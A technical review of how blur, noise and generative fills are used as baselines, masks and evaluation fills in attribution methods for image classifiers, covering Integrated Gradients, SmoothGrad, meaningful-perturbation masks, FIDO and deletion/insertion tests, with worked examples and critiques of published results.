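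However, the fine pattern is not the only cause of the 0.75 jump. Each pixel changes by xᵢ − rᵢ, which both adds the picture and removes the noise. If the score rises because a distracting speck of noise disappears, IG credits the pixel where the speck was. The noise also has small peaks of its own, which the network may respond to before it detects anything in the photograph.

The coarse-to-fine order comes from the flat spectrum of the noise, and noise with a different spectrum would change it. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes noise that keeps the signal-to-noise ratio equal at all frequencies and so corrupts coarse and fine patterns equally fast. A reference image made of such noise would have large blotches as well as fine grain, so it would no longer resemble mid-grey at coarse scales.

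### Frequencies of the model

Mehrpanah and colleagues analyse noise in terms of a different kind of frequency. They keep the picture fixed except for one pixel and follow the score as that pixel goes from black to white. The frequency ν is the number of times the score rises and falls over this range. It describes how the model responds to pixel values, not how quickly brightness varies across the picture, so a pixel in a smooth sky can have a higher ν than one in fine grass.

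Taking a gradient multiplies a wave of frequency ν by 2πν, because faster waves are steeper. The gradient is therefore a high-pass filter, which amplifies small, rapid changes in the score. Averaging over Gaussian noise is a low-pass filter. It multiplies the wave by exp(−2π²τ²ν²), because positive and negative slopes cancel when the noise spans several waves. This factor has the same form as the factor H for a blurred picture, since SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of a model whose score has been blurred across pixel values. Together they form a band-pass filter, which passes mainly a middle range of frequencies. For ordinary SmoothGrad, it peaks at ν = 1/(2πτ), or about 0.16/τ.

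Their main analysis concerns SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging. They give its filter as

ν² · exp(−8π²τ²ν²)

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ν = 1/(2√2·πτ), or about 0.11/τ. With τ = 0.1, the method would favour pixels whose score rises and falls about once between black and white. The paper proves from this formula that two pixels can swap ranks when the noise level changes. Its heatmaps for ResNet-50 differ considerably between noise levels.

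A direct calculation does not support the formula for squared gradients. Averaging can cancel positive and negative slopes, but squares are never negative and cannot cancel. If the score is a sine wave of the pixel's value v, the average squared gradient is

2π²ν² · (1 + cos(4πνv) · exp(−8π²τ²ν²))

As the noise grows, the second term vanishes, leaving the first, which is largest for the fastest waves. The published derivation treats multiplying the gradient by the noise weights as convolving the two, but these operations have different spectra. The table compares a slow pixel (ν = 1) with a fast one (ν = 4), both at the steepest point of their waves, and omits constant factors.

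| Noise standard deviation τ | SmoothGrad, slow and fast | Squared, published formula | Squared, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 4.00 | 1.00 and 16.0 | 1.00 and 16.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 and 1.82 | 0.82 and 0.68 | 0.91 and 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 and 0.17 | 0.45 and 0.00005 | 0.73 and 8.0 |

The band-pass account, including the reversal of ranks, is therefore right for ordinary SmoothGrad. With squared gradients, the fast pixel in this example stays ahead at every noise level. Ranks can still change when a pixel's value lies at the crest of its wave, because its gradient is zero without noise but its average squared gradient is large once noise moves it onto the slopes. This would also explain why squared heatmaps look smoother with more noise, because each pixel's heatmap value settles at the typical steepness of its wave, regardless of where on the wave the pixel lies.

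### Smooth maps and faithful maps

The two kinds of frequency are different but related in photographs. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that when neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, a model with sharper jumps in its score also has grainier gradient maps. Their theorem covers only the high-frequency end of both spectra. They tested it by training networks that differed only in how much they rounded the sharp corner of the ReLU, a common network component. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, sharper corners produced gradient maps with more fine spatial detail.

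If the grain that SmoothGrad removes reflects real jumps in the model, then the clean heatmap explains a smoother substitute for the model. The team calls the resulting difference the explanation gap and measures it by the change in the map's average spatial frequency.

Sturmfels and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the smoothness. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a network can rely on just one pixel from a group. Independent noise makes the values less similar, and the credit may then spread over the whole group. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, but it would mean that SmoothGrad reveals which neighbours the network could use instead, rather than hiding the network's dependence on individual pixels.

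### Choosing a noise level

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to stop users from picking whichever noise level gives the most pleasing picture. One uses a fixed rule to set the level for each image, choosing the τ that maximizes the total squared gradient multiplied by τ to the power 5/2. This removes an arbitrary choice, but the rule's theoretical basis is doubtful because they derive it from the band-pass formula, as the point where the filter best matches the model's spectrum.

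The other remedy, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over all noise levels from zero to a maximum, equally weighted. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's attribution is largest. In one photograph, the network relied on an animal's nose, and the attribution there peaked at a higher noise level than on the rest of the head. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the nose is a more stable feature for the network.

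Insertion and deletion tests on 10,000 ImageNet photographs gave mixed results. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, choosing the noise for each image improved both scores of SmoothGrad-Squared, raising insertion from 0.375 to 0.412 and lowering deletion from 0.209 to 0.170. SpectralLens scored 0.149 on deletion. But for ResNet-50, the usual setting of 10% noise had the best deletion score of the three at 0.157, compared with 0.169 for SpectralLens and 0.187 for the per-image choice.

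Squaring itself made a larger difference on the transformer, where it raised SmoothGrad's insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375. This does not confirm the spectral theory, because squaring also removes the gradients' signs. The tests ranked ordinary gradients by their signed values, so strong gradients of one sign came last. Ranking them by absolute value would show how much of the gain comes from removing the sign alone.

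The team set the maximum noise level just below the point where ResNet-50's confidence on ImageNet began to rise again. As noise increased, confidence first fell, as expected, but beyond that point it rose even though the images contained less and less information. The team suggests that the images had become too unlike the training data, and that larger pixel values inflated the raw scores. This also matters for noise references, because a network may confidently assign a pure noise image to some category. Anyone using a noise reference can check for this by computing the network's scores for several such images.

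### Paths made by denoising

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, offer a more elaborate way to get from noise to a picture. During training, a network learns to remove different amounts of Gaussian noise from images. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Coarse structure emerges before fine detail, again because of the difference between the spectra of photographs and white noise.

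In 2024, *Denoising Diffusion Path* proposed using a diffusion model to build the attribution path. According to the article, the intermediate images of existing paths often lie far from the training data, which makes their gradients noisy. Its own path consists of straight segments along which the model gradually removes noise. The images come from Gaussian distributions centred on the target image, so the method resembles SmoothGrad with a noise level that shrinks along a path. The method satisfies the standard axioms of path methods and can be combined with IG. The article reports clearer heatmaps and better scores than traditional path methods.

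When noise hides detail in a photograph, a trained denoising model fills in detail typical of its training images, which may differ from the original. An intermediate picture can therefore look realistic but contain a texture that the original lacks, and the classifier may respond to that texture. The explanation then depends on the denoising model as well as on the classifier the user wants to understand.

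*Diffusion Models for Attribution* uses diffusion noise without a path. It builds on the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping only the information that a prediction needs. The error left after the best possible denoising indicates how much information the noise has destroyed, and the method uses this relationship to calculate information precisely.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of the path itself in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. They train a flow, a network that gives every image a direction and speed, so that following these directions turns random noise into realistic pictures. To explain a prediction, they run the flow backwards from the photograph to the noise image it would have come from, then sum the classifier's gradients along this path. The path doesn't depend on the classifier and involves no random draw once the flow is trained.

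Zhang and colleagues aim for the flow that turns the noise distribution into the image distribution with the least total effort, measured by squared speed. In this ideal flow every route is a straight line, so the method becomes IG with a noise reference matched to the photograph, and the flow only chooses that reference. A trained flow only approximates the ideal. Extra training with Reflow, a procedure that straightens the routes, made the attributions more consistent between training runs with different random seeds. The method was competitive with other path methods on deletion tests, but they do not claim that it is better in general.

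They also do not claim that the images along the route follow the distribution of real photographs. Halfway along, the images come from a mixture of noise and picture, so the classifier may still be responding to inputs unlike those it saw in training. The starting point is also unusual, because a flow of this kind is reversible and the noise image it reaches completely determines the original photograph. That image may look like random noise to a person and to the classifier, but it retains all the information about the picture.

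## Replacing selected regions with blur or noise

Perturbation methods can change one part of a picture and leave the rest sharp, whereas path methods change the whole picture at once. Fong and Vedaldi use optimisation to choose which part to change. They search for a mask that gives each pixel i a strength mᵢ from 0, which leaves the pixel alone, to 1, which replaces it completely. The resulting mask is the explanation, and anyone can check it by running the model on the altered picture.

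### Three fills and two objectives

The altered pixel depends on the fill, the content that takes the place of the original:

- Constant colour: (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢc, where c is an average colour.
- Noise: (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢηᵢ, where ηᵢ is an independent Gaussian draw for each pixel.
- Blur: the value at pixel i after blurring the image with width σ₀mᵢ, where the maximum width σ₀ is 10 pixels.

In the published formulas, a mask value of 1 means "keep" for the first two fills but "replace" for blur, which looks like a slip.

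Write x̃(m) for the altered image and F for the probability of the category under study. The deletion objective looks for a small region whose loss destroys the prediction:

minimise F(x̃(m)) + λ Σ mᵢ

The preservation objective looks for a small region that is enough to keep it:

minimise −F(x̃(m)) + λ Σ (1 − mᵢ)

The constant λ sets the penalty for a larger region. In one example, a deletion mask with blur lowers the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

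The two objectives can select different regions of the same picture. If a photograph shows several strawberries and any one of them is enough for the network, deletion has to hide them all, while preservation needs to keep only one. The preservation method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) often marked only one of several strawberries or monitors. A region left unmarked by a preservation mask may therefore still contain good evidence.

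### Masks that exploit the network

A search over thousands of mask values can find a pattern that lowers the network's score for an object without hiding it. In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a maypole, a mask with a constant fill lowered the probability from 0.9568 to 0.0000 by adding sharp shapes to the sky while leaving the pole in place. In a picture of an espresso, a search that used all three fills together added swirls along the rim of the cup, with the same effect on the score.

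They restrict the mask in several ways to prevent this. The search works on a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells, which the program enlarges eightfold and smooths with a Gaussian of 5 pixels, so the mask cannot contain pixel-sized structure. At each step the program also randomly shifts the image by a few pixels relative to the mask, which disrupts patterns that work in only one exact position. Finally, a total-variation penalty sums the cubed changes in mask strength between neighbouring cells. A jump from 0 to 1 adds 1³ = 1 to the penalty, while four steps of ¼ add only 4 × (¼)³ = 1/16. The penalty therefore favours soft edges, where the mask has intermediate strengths.

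Constant and noise fills, with their sharper colour contrasts, produced more of these artefacts than blur did. Fong and Vedaldi then tested whether masks learned with blur also work with the other fills. They smoothed the masks, converted them to on-off regions and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. All three fills quickly suppressed the score, so the masked regions matter under more than one kind of removal. Fong and Vedaldi did not test whether masks learned with a constant colour or noise also work with blur.

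A second comparison gives weaker support for blur. In this test, a patch slid across pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and succeeded if the position where it had the largest effect lay on the right object. Blurred patches succeeded in 45.4% of cases and mean-colour patches in 44.5%. However, the blurred patches were circles with soft edges and the others were squares with hard edges, so the small difference may not be due to the fill.

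Researchers disagree about which objective works better. Fong and Vedaldi, in their supplementary materials, preferred the deletion masks because a picture always has some evidence to remove, whereas a low score is hard to raise without creating artefacts. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, saw more artefacts with deletion. They suspect that the deletion objective is too easy to satisfy, because evidence for any of the other 999 ImageNet categories lowers the probability of the right one. Both groups judged by looking at example masks.

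### Masks at partial strength

At half strength, a constant fill halves the contrast of every pattern in the region. With σ₀ = 10, blur at half strength has a width of 5 pixels, which removes fine patterns almost completely and barely affects coarse ones. The table gives the contrast left in a wide region with the same mask strength throughout, for the same σ₀.

| Mask strength | Constant fill, any period | Blur, period 10 | Blur, period 20 | Blur, period 50 | Blur, period 100 |
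|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.7% | 29% | 82% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 25% | below 0.01% | 6% | 64% | 89% |
| 1.00 | 0% | below 0.01% | 0.7% | 45% | 82% |

The search penalizes mask strength, so the strength of a blur mask depends on the size of a pattern as well as its importance. Halving the contrast of a pattern with a 10-pixel period takes a blur strength of only 0.19. A 50-pixel pattern needs 0.94, and a 100-pixel pattern keeps more than half its contrast at any strength. If a network relies equally on a fine texture and a coarse shape, the deletion mask will be faint over the texture and strong over the shape, or will skip the shape because blurring it has too little effect to justify the penalty.

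Some programs instead produce partial blur by mixing the original with one fixed blurred copy, which is how Chang and colleagues describe the method. At half strength, this leaves 50% of the contrast at a period of 10 pixels instead of 0.7%, so the fine pattern fades much as it would under a constant fill. Readers need to know which version produced a blur mask to interpret its intermediate values.

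### Colour and coarse shape survive the blur

Suppose a network recognises flamingos by two cues. The average pinkness of the body, a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, contributes 0.6 to the score. The fine feather pattern on the wing, which repeats every 8 pixels, contributes 0.4. Neither the grey fill nor the background contains any pink.

| Fill | Loss when the body is hidden | Loss when the wing is hidden |
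|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Blur, σ = 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Blur, σ = 20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Blurring mixes pink with background only near the outline, so the body loses about 16% of its average pinkness at σ = 10. The body therefore seems only a quarter as important as the other cue, even though it is more important. The preservation objective has the same problem, because blurring the body preserves most of its contribution.

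A similar effect may explain a surprising result in Fong and Vedaldi's article. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Perturbing a box around the spoon reduced the probability from 0.610 to 0.015, while perturbing one around the jar reduced it only to 0.351. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures contain more spoons than jars. But a jar of sauce is still brown and roughly jar-shaped after a blur of σ = 10, whereas a thin spoon nearly disappears. Repeating the test with a constant colour would help separate the two explanations.

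The animal study is less open to this objection because it compares eyes with feet, which are both small. In 3,558 pictures from 76 categories, the masks on average covered eyes more strongly than feet in every category. The same method could not fairly compare an eye with a broad, evenly coloured flank.

### New evidence in the fill

A grey fill would hide a flamingo's pink, but it would also add a grey patch. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) argue that every way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. If the filled region follows a dog's outline exactly, for instance, the fill itself has the shape of a dog. A fall in the classifier's score can therefore come from the lost content, the added content or both.

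Their remedy is to test a mask without any fill. The program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the marked pixels, cuts it out of the photograph and enlarges it to full size. The classifier then sees only original content. Their saliency metric rewards small rectangles that the network still recognises:

log(max(area, 0.05)) − log(p)

The area is measured as a fraction of the image, and p is the probability of the category after cropping. Lower scores are better. A rectangle covering a quarter of the image with p = 0.8 scores −1.16, compared with 0.22 for the whole image at the same probability.

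Cropping also has drawbacks. Enlarging the rectangle changes the size of every pattern, which can affect the network, and a rectangle around two distant marks includes everything between them. Cropping tests only whether a region is sufficient, so it cannot replace the deletion objective. Dabkowski and Gal still needed a fill to produce masks, and they used random colours. They trained a second network to predict the mask in one pass, which avoids a separate search for each picture.

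### Fixing the size of the region

The weight λ has no natural value, because it balances a score against an area. Different values give different masks, and there is no criterion for choosing among them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes this choice by fixing the area. For each of six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, the method finds the region that gives the highest score when it is preserved and the rest is blurred. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these regions that scores at least as high as the original image.

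To enforce the mask's target area, the program sorts the mask values and penalises their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. This also pushes the values towards 0 or 1, so partial blur occurs mainly at the edges. A smoothing step based on maxima instead of averages keeps those edges soft without weakening the interior.

The article does not give the maximum blur width. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* has a default of 20 pixels, twice the earlier setting. The code stores eight copies of the picture at evenly spaced blur widths and mixes the two closest to the requested width, so weak blur acts partly as a fade. At a mask strength of 0.07, a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels should keep a fifth of its contrast, but the mixture leaves half.

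One test checks whether the peak of the heatmap lies on the object. On PASCAL VOC images with VGG16, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses a network's internal activations, scored 86.6%, and always choosing the centre of the image scored 69.6%. With ResNet-50 on the same images, Grad-CAM led by 90.4% to 88.9%, and it also led with both networks on COCO. The code offers fading to black as an alternative to blur, but these results do not compare the two.

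Fong and colleagues also report that the score rose steadily with the size of the preserved region in 98.45% of ImageNet validation pictures. The test is lenient because it considers only regions smaller than the extremal one. A picture whose extremal region covers 5% or 10% of its area has at most one smaller region to compare, so it passes automatically.

In a picture of a porcupine, preserving about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole picture. The network also received a blurred version of the rest, so this result does not show that it needs only that 15%.

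Trędowicz and colleagues try to reduce this leak. Their 2026 method, SEAMS, still fills hidden areas mostly with blur, drawing a new σ between 15 and 25 pixels at each step. It also mixes in a distractor, which is a rotated, swirled and recoloured copy of the same picture, so that the search cannot rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. In a fully hidden area, the distractor's weight equals the mask's budget, which is the share of the image the mask may keep. This budget starts at 25% and shrinks during the search.

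For ten pictures and a small vision transformer, the final budget averaged 1.7%. By the method's formula, the fill is 98.3% blur at that point, so the distractor has almost disappeared. With only blur as the fill, the same masks kept the category's probability at 0.93 on average. The sharp region is impressively small, but this probability also reflects any information the network could get from the blurred surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe their regions as sufficient only together with the fill.

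Their results are evidence that blur masks do not merely mark whatever a blur changes most, because different networks would then give similar masks for the same picture. Masks for a small vision transformer and a small convolutional network overlapped by only 13%, measured as shared area divided by combined area, while repeated searches on the same network overlapped by about 60%.

### Rate-distortion explanations

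Noise fills allow a more exact definition of relevance, because one can ask what the model does on average over all possible replacements. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrow the idea from data compression. Keep a set S of pixels and draw the others at random from a distribution. The distortion is the expected squared change in the score:

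D(S) = E[½(F(x) − F(y))²]

Here y is the partly random picture. The explanation is the smallest set S whose distortion stays below a chosen limit.

Squaring the difference makes this stricter than the preservation objective, which rewards any rise in the score. It also penalises variation in the score. If the original score is 0.9, a fill that always gives 0.8 has a distortion of 0.005. A fill that gives 0.8 half the time and 1.0 the other half has the same distortion, even though its average score is 0.9.

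Finding the smallest set is extremely hard. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer that is much better, in the worst case, than keeping every pixel. In practice they use a mask with intermediate values and minimise

D(m) + λ Σ (1 − mᵢ)

where each altered pixel is (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢnᵢ and n is the random image. They avoid drawing thousands of samples by estimating how the mean and variance of the noise change from one layer of the network to the next.

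The random image comes from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data. In one version, each pixel varies independently, which produces grain like ordinary noise. The other uses the 30 strongest patterns of variation in the training images. These tend to be coarse in photographs, so this fill should consist of broad patches with little grain. It can therefore hide large shapes without adding the sharp specks that attract artefacts.

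The test used 50 handwritten digits and 50 small photographs. It started from random images and restored the pixels in order of relevance. Distortion fell fastest with the new method when few pixels were restored in both collections, but other methods did better on the photographs when more were restored. The new method had an advantage because it was designed to minimise distortion under the same kind of random fill that the test used, while the other methods were designed for other purposes.

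Later versions changed what the mask acts on. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) lets the mask act on any representation from which a program can rebuild the picture. If the representation lists spatial frequencies, for example, the mask can randomise the coarse patterns and keep the fine ones, which blur cannot do. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions extensions with random fills that match real data more closely.

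### Fills painted by a generative model

Chang and colleagues take that last idea furthest. Their method, FIDO, estimates what the classifier would predict if a region's contents were unknown, by averaging over plausible contents. A generative model fills in the missing pixels based on the visible ones. Because this model requires an exact specification of which pixels are missing, FIDO learns a probability for each pixel and samples masks in which every pixel is either kept or replaced.

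They ran the same search with six fills on ResNet and all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box around the marked pixels does not match a box drawn by a person. The last column gives Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric. Lower is better for both measures.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
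| Blur, σ = 10 | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of visible neighbours | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual Attention GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The last two rows show learned generative models. The GAN, which produces the most realistic pictures, had by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that its masks mark small, informative details, sometimes in the background, so they need not match a box around the whole object.

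Both measures use the smallest box that contains every marked pixel, so one stray pixel in a corner can extend the box across the picture. Fills that are prone to artefacts therefore score much worse. A baseline that ignored the network and placed a box covering half the picture at its centre had a localisation error of 46.9% and a metric of 0.414. Only the GAN did better on the metric, and only the neighbour average did slightly better on localisation.

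The neighbour average is a kind of blur that leaves out the hidden pixels. Their colour therefore doesn't affect the fill, which may be why the neighbour average beat ordinary blur on both measures. But the blur also extends further than the average's window of 15 by 15 pixels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving those pixels out.

A smaller test on 1,000 pictures compared the effects of the fill and the search separately. Fong and Vedaldi's search with blur scored 1.097, where lower is better. Switching to FIDO's search improved the score to 0.763, and then replacing the blur with the GAN improved it to −0.092. Using the GAN with the older search gave scores from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the threshold for counting a pixel as hidden. A method can also score well without a realistic fill, since Dabkowski and Gal's mask-predicting network, trained without a generative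 model, reached 0.076 on the full set.

A generative fill can also put the hidden object back. If a goose's head is visible, the generative model may generate a plausible body, which will then seem unimportant even if the classifier relies on it. The small size of FIDO's masks therefore partly reflects how much the generative model can reconstruct. Chang and colleagues accept that the quality of their explanations depends on that model.

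Recent work has nonetheless used generative fills. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that used them to remove tumours or to replace lesions with healthy tissue. The fill has a clear meaning in such cases because the aim is to find out what the model would predict for a healthy patient. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) adds a generative fill to LIME, a widely used method that hides patches of an image, normally by replacing each with its mean colour. It also lets the user extend the hidden area beyond the patch. This could help to cover the rim of an object, since the generative model might redraw the object if its rim stayed visible.

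### Using several fills

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) averages the objective over several supposedly uninformative images instead of relying on a single fill, because even a uniform patch may be informative to a network. In the flamingo example, averaging grey with blur at σ = 10 gives a loss of 0.35 for the body and 0.40 for the wing. The ranking is still wrong, but the gap is much smaller than with blur alone.

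*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses one fill for each picture. The method measures how much a concept, such as smiling, contributes to a prediction. It covers the patches that show the concept with each of seven fills, including blur, black, white, the mean colour and mixtures with noise. It then uses a separate vision-language model, which represents pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers, to identify the fill that best removes the concept. Blur might score poorly for the flamingo's body because the pink is still there. But the classifier could still detect a concept that the vision-language model no longer detects, or it could react to the fill itself. Because the fill varies from picture to picture, it may also account for some of the difference between two attributions.

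## Tests that judge explanations by blurring or noising pixels

Attributions can't be checked against known correct answers, because people explain a network when they don't know how it works. Researchers therefore usually test a heatmap by changing the pixels it ranks as important and recording how the model's output changes. Like a mask, this test needs a fill to replace those pixels, and the choice of fill can determine which explanation method scores best.

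### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an attribution method and the most popular pair of tests. In the deletion test, the tester ranks the pixels by attribution, replaces the top few with a constant colour, runs the model on the altered picture and records the probability of the category. The tester then does the same with the next few pixels, and so on until no original pixels are left. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a small area is good. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as each third of the picture is removed, the area is 0.28. If it falls steadily to 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.45.

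The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the same order, most important first. A good explanation makes the model's score for the class rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas to avoid spurious evidence. A network may mistake an oval restored region on a constant background for a balloon. Blur removes most of the fine detail without surrounding the restored regions with sharp edges. They add that the blurred canvas gave every method a higher score. This second reason is weak, because a canvas that still shows the object's coarse shape could also raise every score.

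RISE rejected blur for its deletion test because a good classifier can usually make up for a small blurred region by using the surroundings and the low frequencies that remain. But its insertion test starts from a blurred image that already contains those low frequencies, so restoring pixels earns credit mainly for fine detail.

### Accuracy-information curves

*XRAI* (2019) introduced a variant of insertion that measures how much information the test has restored instead of how many pixels. It also starts from a blurred copy and puts back the most important pixels, which produces a partly restored picture called a bokeh image. The tester compresses this image and divides its file size by that of the compressed original to get the information level. The tester repeats this for many pictures and groups the bokeh images by information level. The accuracy information curve shows the share of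 each group that the network classifies correctly. The softmax information curve shows the probability of the category relative to its value for the original picture.

*IDGI* (2023) uses typical settings. It makes 25 bokeh images from each picture and blurs the canvas with a radius of 20 pixels, which means σ = 20 in the software it uses.

File size mostly measures fine detail, since smooth areas compress well. Restoring a patch of clear sky adds almost nothing to the information level, while restoring a patch of grass adds a lot. Coarse shapes add nothing, because the blurred image already contains them. Isolated sharp pixels on a blurred background also compress poorly, so the test penalises heatmaps that highlight scattered pixels.

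### Why a shared fill gives an advantage

In a linear model, replacing a pixel with its reference value lowers the score by the pixel's IG attribution, wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Removing the pixels with the largest attributions first therefore minimizes the area under the deletion curve, and restoring them first maximizes the area under the insertion curve. No attribution method can beat IG on such a model when the test uses the same reference image as IG, whether blurred or black.

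For example, a model might compute F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness values of two pixels. The first pixel lies on a thin grey line against black and has brightness 0.2. The second lies deep inside a bright area and has brightness 0.9. Blurring lowers them to 0.05 and 0.85.

| Fill | Loss from first pixel | Loss from second pixel | Best to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 | 1.80 | Second |
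| Blurred copy | 0.45 | 0.10 | First |
| Uniform noise in place of the pixel, on average | −0.90 | 0.80 | Second |
| Uniform noise added to the pixel, on average | −1.50 | −1.00 | Second |

Every row uses the same model and picture, yet the ranking that scores better when pixels are replaced with black scores worse when they are blurred. The blurred test makes the second pixel look unimportant because blurring hardly changes it.

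*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) states two propositions about such models. With a zero fill, IG with a zero reference, gradient times input, single-pixel replacement and RISE get the best deletion scores. RISE blacks out random parts of the picture many times and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it stayed visible. All four methods rank the pixels by wᵢxᵢ, the drop in the model's output when pixel i is set to zero.

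The second proposition is about adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel's existing value. This changes the score by wᵢ times the noise, so the change no longer depends on the pixel's brightness. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best, since both give wᵢ in a linear model.

They are right that only the weights matter, but their order is backwards. The noise averages ½, so it brightens the pixels and raises the score wherever the weight is positive. In the example, the first pixel comes first in the gradient order, and the average score goes from 2.4 to 3.9 and then 4.9. The opposite order gives 2.4, 3.4 and 4.9, so the area under the score curve is smaller. If the noise averaged zero, every order would give the same expected result.

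The proposition also describes a different operation from the one in the experiments. The experiments replace the pixel with noise, so the average loss is wᵢ(xᵢ − ½), which is the attribution from expected gradients with uniform noise.

### The ablation of 2020

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports an early comparison of reference images. The researchers computed attributions for 1,000 correctly classified test images with each type of reference. They then replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either the mean or the pixels' own blurred values, and plotted the network's output for the true category as a fraction of its original value. They used a random ranking as a control.

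References drawn from the training photographs or from uniform noise did better than most others under both fills. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test blurred the pixels, where it matched the photograph and noise references. This is expected from the linear argument, because the reference and the fill were the same blurred copy, with σ = 20. It does not show that the blurred reference explains the network more accurately.

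The team also removed a box around the centre of mass of each heatmap, because the neighbours of a single removed pixel still reveal a lot about it. All the references scored about the same on this test and only slightly better than random noise. A random heatmap's centre of mass is near the middle of the photograph, where objects tend to be, so even its box is likely to be over the object.

Sturmfels and colleagues are cautious about all these results. They ask whether the uniform noise reference would do better if the test also used uniform noise, and leave that to future work. Every method used 500 samples, although constant references need fewer to converge than random ones. They also repeat an objection by Hooker and colleagues, who introduced a retraining test in 2019. The network was not trained on pictures with pixels removed, so its output may fall because the picture is strange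 rather than because the removed pixels were informative. But IG also computes its gradients on pictures unlike the training data, so the objection applies to the explanations as well as the tests.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) illustrates the problem by including random noise in a comparison of attribution methods. According to the paper, the score falls both because the removed pixels held information and because the remaining pixels are isolated. A heatmap with scattered peaks can therefore do well on deletion partly because removing the pixels it ranks highest breaks up the picture more.

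### Eleven fills on the same heatmaps

To measure how much the fill matters, Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures, and scored the heatmaps with eleven fills. The ranking of methods on the deletion test changed greatly from fill to fill, so anyone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a fill that favoured it. Deletion was just as unreliable in a second experiment with a vision transformer and nine fills.

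Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered picture was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal activations for that picture and for the nearest training picture. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were out of distribution by this measure. They argue that insertion starts from such a strange image that it favours whichever method makes the picture look familiar soonest. The rankings could then agree across fills without measuring what the network relied on in the original photograph.

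Most of the deletion score came from pictures close to the training data. This is partly because the score is the area under the probability curve, which builds up while the probability is still high, usually when few pixels have changed. The result doesn't fully answer the out-of-distribution objection, because methods differ in how soon they make the probability collapse, and it may collapse because the altered picture is unlike the training data.

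The eleven fills were:

- zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean and median colours, and the picture's own mean colour;
- uniform noise and Gaussian noise;
- pixels shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
- the picture with either the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

Gaussian blur is not on the list, so the 80% figure does not apply directly to the usual insertion test, which starts from a blurred image. A blurred photograph probably resembles a network's training images more than noise does, but it also keeps more of the object.

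### Removing information and staying familiar

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove information while keeping the picture close to the training data. They measured removal by how much the fill reduced the overall size of the network's raw scores. None of the existing fills did both well, and those that removed more information also made the pictures less like the training data. The ResNet50 assigned several fills to a category with high confidence, although fills are supposed to be empty.

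Generative fills can restore the removed evidence, such as a goose's body or the snow behind a husky. In one example, filling in a random set of pixels produced the same content as filling in a well-structured region, so two very different heatmaps would get similar deletion scores.

The proposed fill depends on the network but not on the picture. It is an image optimized to bring the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. If they were exactly zero, only the last layer's constant terms would contribute to the raw scores. The optimization fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and changes only the phases, which determine where the wave patterns line up. The fill therefore has the frequency content of an average photograph, unlike a blurred image or white noise.

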